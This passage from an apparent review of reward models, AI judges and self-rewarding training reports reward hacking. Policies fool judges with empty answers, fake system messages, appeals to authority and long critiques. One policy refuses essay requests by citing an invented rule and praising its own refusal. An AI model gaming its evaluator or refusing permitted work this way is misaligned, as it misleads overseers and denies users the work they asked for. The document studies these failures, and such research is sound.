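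The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their values can be compared between rows but not with each other. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy in training. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, but training results differed by only 1.2. The model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine produced the best training result.

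Best-of-16 only selects from what the starting model writes, while PPO changes what the model writes, so distribution shift could explain why the benchmark predicts best-of-16 results better than PPO results. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy or the training prompts, but they do not establish how the mismatch causes them. Their benchmark is still useful for ruling out very poor reward models.

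Later studies found weak links too. Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37, the highest of the three benchmarks compared, but its correlation with best-of-n results was only 0.26. The 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found may therefore not extend to personal taste.

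A reward model's accuracy correlates weakly with training results partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. In a small simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, and training on the true rewards made it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the reward model wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy settled directly on the best one. Shang and colleagues also devised a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the policy's current average. This version usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

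More training can make a reward model more accurate but less useful for training a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that write out which of two stories is better instead of giving each a number. Models trained to reason first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, models that answered immediately produced a better policy at its peak. One reasoning model also trained a better policy at an earlier stage, when its accuracy was 79.2 percent, than later, when its accuracy was 82.3 percent.

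Raychev and colleagues measured story quality with another learned model. That model also answered immediately, so it might share the preferences of the reward models that answered immediately. A different AI judge preferred the stories from the immediate-answer side in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, the learned model also rated a policy highly even though 94 percent of the policy's stories had the same opening line.

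A more direct approach is to check the reward model on the policy's own outputs during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with an answer key for 25,600 samples per run. Its reward is a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct. These estimates differed from the true success rates by an average of about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a more conventional version of the judge. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat as the policy changed, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A learned scorer can therefore tolerate some distribution shift. But this was a fairly short run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, on questions with known answers. Without an answer key, people would have to judge the answers to make the same check.

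### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

The most direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. In the length example, comparisons among answers of 300, 400 and 500 words would show no preference for length, so the retrained model would stop rewarding longer answers.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining over four rounds. In place of a human labeller, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the labelling model's score for the policy's answers fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

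Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is a problem for self-improvement loops, which normally build on their latest model, because restarting prevents damage from accumulating but also limits how much the model can improve.

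At a minute per comparison, 1,000 labels would take one person about 17 hours, far less than judging every answer. But the training loop would then need people in every round, and the labels would be only as good as their judgment of the policy's newest answers. A developer could avoid human labelling in the loop by using a large frozen reward model to label the comparisons, as in the experiment. The policy would then learn indirectly from that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

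Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the existing comparisons. Their method multiplies each comparison's weight by how many times as likely each of its two answers has become under the current policy. If both answers have become ten times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much. They report better results than standard RLHF and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

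This keeps the loop closed, but a few comparisons can come to dominate the training. The sampling error in their bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting an increase in the largest weight from 1 to 100 would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. Reweighting also can't supply evidence that isn't in the data. If the longest answer has 300 words, reweighting can't show that quality falls to 0 at 800 words.

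### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that their scores may be unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for cases where a larger reward model is not feasible. The training reward can be the average of the scores or, more pessimistically, the lowest one.

Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary answer a score of 5. One of them gives a bad answer 30, and the other four give it 0. The bad answer wins if answers are ranked by their average score, 6 to 5, but loses if they are ranked by their lowest score. Ranking by the lowest score can also penalise good answers. An excellent but unfamiliar answer might get 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, and would then lose to the ordinary answer because of the 2. A loop meant to find new kinds of good answer would often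 have this problem.

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to matching retraining on all the comparisons together. However, the ensemble members had learned from different rounds of labels, so the experiment still relied on fresh feedback.

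Once trained, an ensemble of reward models can run without people, but it helps only if its members make different mistakes. If five models each overrate 1 percent of outputs independently, all five will overrate only one output in ten billion. But if they all learned to overrate padding from the same comparisons, they will all score a padded answer too high, and neither the average nor the lowest score will reveal the error.

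Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes when they start from the same language model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from, or from its close relatives, even when their training data differ. Wolf and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

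### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a newer method that gives the reward model information about how the policy is changing. Besides the text of an answer, the reward model receives the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes as it processes that answer. R2M gradually gives the hidden states more weight during training.

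After each policy update, R2M takes a group of answers to the same prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. It changes only the final scoring layer and a small component that combines the hidden states with the text, so each update takes little enough compute to run at every step.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. R2M raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 28.4 to 34.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and from 21.9 to 24.8 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On a summarisation task, it raised the unadjusted win rate from 75.3 to 81.6 percent.

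The hidden states seem to provide useful information. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave the Llama policy a win rate of 31.0 percent, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4 percent. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons also rose, from 72.3 percent to between 77 and 79 percent. The win rates are better evidence because such accuracy predicts training results poorly, although they too come from an AI judge.

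R2M needs no new human labels, but its reward model learns from rankings that it made itself. If it gives a padded answer the highest score in a group, the next update teaches it to prefer that answer more strongly. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. R2M also makes the reward model less independent of the policy, because changing the policy's parameters can now change the score for the same text.

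## Can an AI judge take the place of people?

A reward model returns a number without an explanation, and changing what it rewards requires new comparisons. An AI judge follows written instructions, so a developer can change its standards by editing a sentence. It can also grade every answer in a training run. Schaul accepted that such feedback could run without people but expected policies to exploit it, and experiments published in 2026 mostly support his expectation.

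### From human labels to AI labels

The best-known early design is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. The judge was given written principles, 16 in all, and one was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had the same model criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

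In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received one principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gave the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and trained the policy against it. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked better.

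Crowd-workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. The comparison was slightly biased against the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them earlier under instructions that probably favoured evasive refusals, while the final test told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. AI labels are easier to update when the instructions change, since this only takes new principles and some computing time. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

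Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons labelled by PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then trained a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 Large against each reward model. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's in 71 percent of comparisons, and the human-feedback policy's in 73 percent. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

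They also replaced the reward model with a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to become stale as the policy changed. In the dialogue task, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66 percent of the time. This is a small example of a model improving by learning from its own judgments.

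Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea repeatedly in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It then graded its own answers out of five, averaging three gradings for each answer. The researchers paired the highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to a prompt and used DPO on these pairs to train the next model.

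According to GPT-4, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9 percent of the time before the self-graded rounds, 15.4 percent after one and 20.4 percent after two. The model's own grades also came to agree better with human rankings, so it improved at judging answers as well as writing them. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, and they expected the gains to level off.

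By 2026, AI judging was a routine part of training. Lambert describes how it spread from preference labels to evaluation, and then to rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a task. Developers may also come to use their last model to judge the next one, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a natural path. The judge would then be weaker than the model being trained, whereas Lee and colleagues mostly used a larger judge.

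### When judging is easier than producing

The argument for letting a model grade itself is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer in one step.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this advantage, known as the generation-verification gap, by comparing how often a single answer from the model is correct with how often the judge's pick from several answers is correct. The gap is positive if the judge's picks are correct more often. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that the model's answers have to vary, because a judge can't improve on a model that always gives the same one.

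Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 correctly 40 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct. If the judge accepted 90 percent of the wrong answers too, only 40 percent of the accepted answers would be correct, the same share as without filtering.

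A positive gap at the start can disappear during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems and grade its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning.

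At first the model accepted about 96 percent of its correct answers and 65 percent of its wrong ones. Its judgments were somewhat informative, since 28 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 21 percent of all its answers. After training, it accepted 91 percent of its wrong answers, and about 21 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

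The same answers also fooled other judges. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed let through 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. Like the reward-model ensembles discussed earlier, the panel is weak because its members share mistakes.

A judge can only overrate answers that are wrong, so the gap between its pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the policy's error rate. When Zhou let the models reason, their accuracy before training was 76 to 88 percent, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The severe result therefore applies to tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also where a self-improvement loop could help most.

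Zhou found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's worked well on these problems. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution had barely helped, since it still accepted 72 percent. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This one could solve about 93 percent of these problems, so working independently it should have accepted at most about 7 percent of wrong answers. The 72 percent rate means that it was mostly following the policy's answer instead of recomputing the solution.

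Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only when answers can be matched exactly and the judge can usually solve the problem. It doesn't work for essays, which have no single correct answer. On a problem too hard for the judge, it would reject correct answers because they differ from its own wrong one.

### What recovery from a poor start means

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a self-rewarding loop can recover from a poor start, but in a narrower sense than it sounds. No judge reads the answers in their analysis. The reward is the log-probability that the model itself gives to an answer:

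r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

They measure the quality of the start by κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the model always gives its favourite answer a probability of one half, κ is 2. If it gives its favourite only 1 percent, κ is 100. A single round of training counts as a failure on a prompt if the new model's favourite still has a probability of one half or less. For some problems, the failure rate is at least on the order of

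√(κ × log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. One round is therefore unreliable when κ is large. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the initial κ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

The exact solution for KL-penalised training, given earlier, shows why. If the reward is log π and the KL coefficient is 1, the best new policy is obtained by squaring the old probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. In the multiplication example, the model starts with 60 percent on the wrong answer, 398. One round raises this to 69 percent, a second to 84 percent and a third to 96 percent. Recovery here means that the model becomes confident in the answer it initially favoured, whether or not that answer is correct.

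The theorem is encouraging for a model that usually favours the right answer but does not give it reliably. It assumes that the model keeps a clear favourite answer to each prompt throughout training. It doesn't directly cover the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, because the grade a model gives an answer when prompted can conflict with the probability it assigns to that answer.

### Biases in AI judges

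*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges tend to favour models similar to themselves and occasionally invent grading criteria. Judges are also sensitive to the order of the two answers they compare. Lee and colleagues found this especially in smaller judges, so they ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

When a model judges its own answers in a self-rewarding loop, favouring its own output doesn't change their ranking if every answer gets the same bonus. This bias does distort comparisons between different models, including the benchmarks that developers use to check the trained model. Biases towards features that vary between answers do more harm in training, because the model can learn to produce more of those features.

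Length can sway an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to persuade a judge that solutions were wrong. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it convinced the judge on almost every problem.

Judges can also be too lenient on work that looks tidy but has underlying faults. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of using AI judges to improve prompts for contract review and code assessment. One program would eventually crash because it kept reserving memory without releasing it. The judge rated it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert rated it 1. Another program silently discarded every error. The judge identified the relevant code but praised it as defensive, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

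In the same project, an automated optimiser rewrote the prompt of a contract-review system so that every explanation included the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 percent, but the system was no better at finding faults in contracts.

### Answers that praise themselves

A judge that reasons before grading might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a design like that of the gold-model experiment. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

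Judges that scored answers without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. As policies trained against these judges approached the judges' maximum score of 9, their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Some reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained against them also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

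| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (maximum 100) | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each task | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

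Agreement on a fixed test set barely predicts the outcome. Two of the reasoning judges have nearly equal agreement (86.0 and 85.9) but opposite results.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of the most successful policy, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to cheat. When asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note that praised the refusal as correct. All of the roughly 100 examples they inspected followed this strategy. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high scores.

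The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this 8-billion-parameter policy's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Gemini 2.5.

Judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had probably copied its flaws too, so whatever fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. A rising gold score can therefore itself come from reward hacking. The policies that started from Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so training against such judges does not always produce this strategy.

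### A judge's ability and its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They found that weakening their judge sped up the hacking, but this change both lowers the judge's absolute ability and puts it further behind the policy, so the result alone can't show which matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing policies of different sizes with judges of different sizes.

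Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, in 12 pairings with frozen judges that had no answer key. Wang measured a judge's ability before training as the probability that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing. Wang then measured how badly the judge was fooled by dividing the rise in its false acceptance rate by the largest rise possible. A judge that went from accepting 20 percent of wrong answers to accepting 60 percent was 50 percent fooled, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

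| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Judge's ability | Steps until 50% fooled | Fooled in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 6.3× | 0.84 | 26 | 82% | 33% → 25% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 4.9× | 0.87 | 90 | 41% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 3.1× | 0.74 | 19 | 98% | 33% → 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.0× | 0.81 | 37 | 65% | 61% → 59% |

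The 0.5B policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy fooled the 7B judge. If a judge's lead over the policy determined how long it lasted, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The lower two rows show the same pattern. Over all 12 pairings, more capable judges were fooled less badly, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

This suggests, though not decisively, that a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the policy. Wang reports that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and even that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Size is an imperfect guide to ability. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policies fooled a Qwen model 37 to 41 percent of the time, a Llama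 model 67 percent and an OLMo model 85 percent.

No pairing of policy and judge raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points. The 1.5B policy gained 5 points in the same number of steps when it was rewarded for correct answers instead, so the judges were limiting its improvement. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain with either reward. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent, confidently worded solutions that either set the problem up wrongly or made an arithmetic error. The 7B judge accepted one that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

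### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy can only exploit those that it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first from a simple product:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

One study tested 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems. Some contained only punctuation, some claimed to be correct without giving a solution, and others imitated instructions to the grader. Six judges compared each answer with a reference answer, which should have made their task easy. They were 93 to 99 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but most of them accepted some kinds of empty answer more than half the time.

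In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. It falsely appealed to authority in 2.13 percent of its answers before training, and the judge accepted 61 percent of such appeals. It gave an empty explanation of why its answer was correct in 0.59 percent, and the judge accepted 90 percent of those. The exposures were

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

The judge was more vulnerable to the empty explanation, but the appeal to authority earned more rewards per step at the start. The policy exploited the appeal first, at step 60, within the range of 44 to 153 that Lyu and colleagues had predicted. In another run, the policy produced fake system messages in 1.87 percent of its answers and empty explanations in 1.40 percent, but the judge accepted only 30 percent of the fake messages. The exposure was 1.4 for the fake messages and 3.2 for the empty explanations, and the policy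 exploited the empty explanations first.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. This matches the earlier finding by Shang and colleagues that training does little to reinforce rare outputs. Exposure predicts only which trick the policy exploits first, because a trick that the judge accepts more often can take over later if the policy still produces it.

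Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge rejects most of the others. If the judge accepts one of the eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets 0.5. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore gets the most weight on problems the policy rarely solves.

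A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A judge with 97.9 percent accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3 percent accuracy, was exploited in only one. This is compatible with Wang's finding that more capable judges resist exploitation better, because Wang's policies exploited ordinary-looking mistakes. A test on ordinary answers can measure a judge's weakness to those mistakes, but it may miss a weakness to empty answers because it contains few, if any, of them.

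Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the tricks to the policy's fine-tuning data. Without these examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of the 14 kinds of trick only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03. Three control runs without the added examples also showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is strong evidence about which known flaw a policy exploits first, but not about how often policies discover such flaws unaided. Such an audit would also miss any trick the auditors had not thought of.

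### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could protect a weak judge. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model started slightly less accurate than the judge, which solved about 67 percent of the problems itself, but soon overtook it. When the judge read only the solutions, the reward kept rising after the model's accuracy began to fall.

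In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution, and the judge read both sides. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the judge alone and 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more steps. This is probably the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

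Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and about half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words to stop the critic from winning by length. Although debate gives the judge better evidence, they expect that without such limits it would usually end with the critic hacking the judge. They report that Wells and colleagues found critics doing this with spurious objections in a similar experiment.

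### Agreement that does not carry over

If a developer chooses an AI judge because it agrees with people on a small sample, that agreement may not hold on a larger one. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories of code that senior engineers had scored, until the judge's scores matched theirs exactly in 80 percent of cases. With the same prompt, the judge matched the reference scores in only 51.9 percent of cases on the full set of 54 directories.

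The judge matched 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80 percent) and 28 of all 54 (52 percent). The 54 include the original 15, so the drop on new material was larger than the overall rate suggests. The judge matched 16 of the 39 new directories, or 41 percent.

Wahi tested six versions of the prompt, each on the full set. Four attempts to improve the scoring criteria produced no gain over the original 46.3 percent agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the criteria, raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Like Zhou's remedy, this change controls what the judge must write before it reaches a verdict. But the gain amounts to five more directories out of 54, from single runs.

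People had scored only the original 15 directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a language model that Wahi's team had tuned to match the engineers, so some of the mismatches may be that model's errors rather than the judge's. Engineers would need to score those 39 directories to determine which mismatches were the judge's errors.

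## Can a model learn from agreement among its own answers?

Agreement is a simpler signal than an AI judge's score, which requires the judge to read the answer. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Related methods reward the model for being confident in what it writes. Both signals come from the model being trained, so training needs no people, answer key or second model. It still needs a supply of questions, and rewarding agreement works only where a program can tell whether two final answers match, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

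### Majority votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested the voting method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of questions without answers, 16 in most of their experiments.
2. Have the current model answer each question 32 times.
3. Extract the final answers and treat the most common one as correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that final answer and 0 to the others, then update the model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

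Reinforcement learning with an answer key often samples about this many responses anyway, so the vote adds almost no computing cost.

The method relies on a majority being right more often than a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula. If N answers are independent and each is right with probability p, then for odd N

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

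Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N answers are right. Suppose there are only two possible answers and 15 votes, so the right answer needs at least 8. The majority is then right 79 percent of the time if p is 0.6, but only 21 percent of the time if p is 0.4. More votes move both figures further from 50 percent, to about 98 and 2 percent with 101 votes.

When a model's wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can be the most common one even if it appears less than half the time. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 10 percent of the time, so a vote will usually pick out the correct one. This helps in mathematics, where mistakes can lead to many different answers.

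In the running example, though, the model answers 17 × 24 with 408 on 40 percent of tries and 398 on the rest. Rewarding correct answers gave an average push of +0.24 towards 408. Rewarding agreement among 15 answers gives a push of about −0.13, towards 398.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if training fully optimised the vote reward in each round, with a KL penalty of β, the odds of the leading answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. At β = 1, the probability of 398 would rise from 60 percent to 80, 92 and then 97 percent over three rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

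### Confidence

A confidence reward uses the model's token probabilities instead of a vote. One version rewards low entropy at each token. Entropy is 0.69 nats when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99 percent. Another version, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from equal across the whole vocabulary. A third uses the probability of the entire response.

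These rewards also strengthen whatever the model already tends to produce, and each can be raised in its own way without improving the answer. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so shorter responses tend to score higher. At 95 percent per token, a 20-token response has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token response has a probability of 0.00004. Rewarding low average entropy encourages repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 900 perfectly predictable tokens cuts the average to 0.05.

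He and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five such rewards. The probability reward made the model's answers very short, and two entropy rewards made it repeat itself. The model degraded more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

### Collapse onto a single answer

Early results with majority voting look strong. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on recent competition questions. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level for all three sets. For two of them, MATH and a collection of older competition problems, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the true answers.

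The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The peak was about 75 percent of the level training on true answers eventually reached. As accuracy fell, the vote reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The same happened on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed on DAPO.

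After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to essentially every question and surrounded the answer with meaningless text. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a stranger failure, in which a model trained on majority votes simplified a fraction correctly, worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, and then gave its final answer as 0.

Either habit can earn full reward. If all 32 responses to every question end in the same number, every vote is unanimous. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage reasoning that is sound or that leads to that answer.

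This outcome is worse than the per-question calculation predicts. That calculation assumes that the leading answer to each question never changes, so the model should keep its correct majorities and become more confident in them, but the collapsed model lost those majorities too. Training on one question changes the parameters the model uses for all the others, so a habit that wins votes on some questions can spread to the rest.

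He et al. tried to fix the problem by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, training on one problem can also improve its answers to others. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model with an entropy reward on one problem at a time, using six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, but the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

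Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each update to the parameters is the sum of small changes from all the questions in a batch. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong votes do harm when they push the parameters in the same direction.

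Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong vote and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ be the average alignment between the changes that different questions contribute under true answers, and ρₑ the average alignment between the errors that wrong votes add. If the individual errors and changes are about equally large, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from true answers, has size R, where

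R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Suppose 30 percent of the votes are wrong and ρ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.04 with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct changes (ρₑ = 0.02), R is 0.35 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

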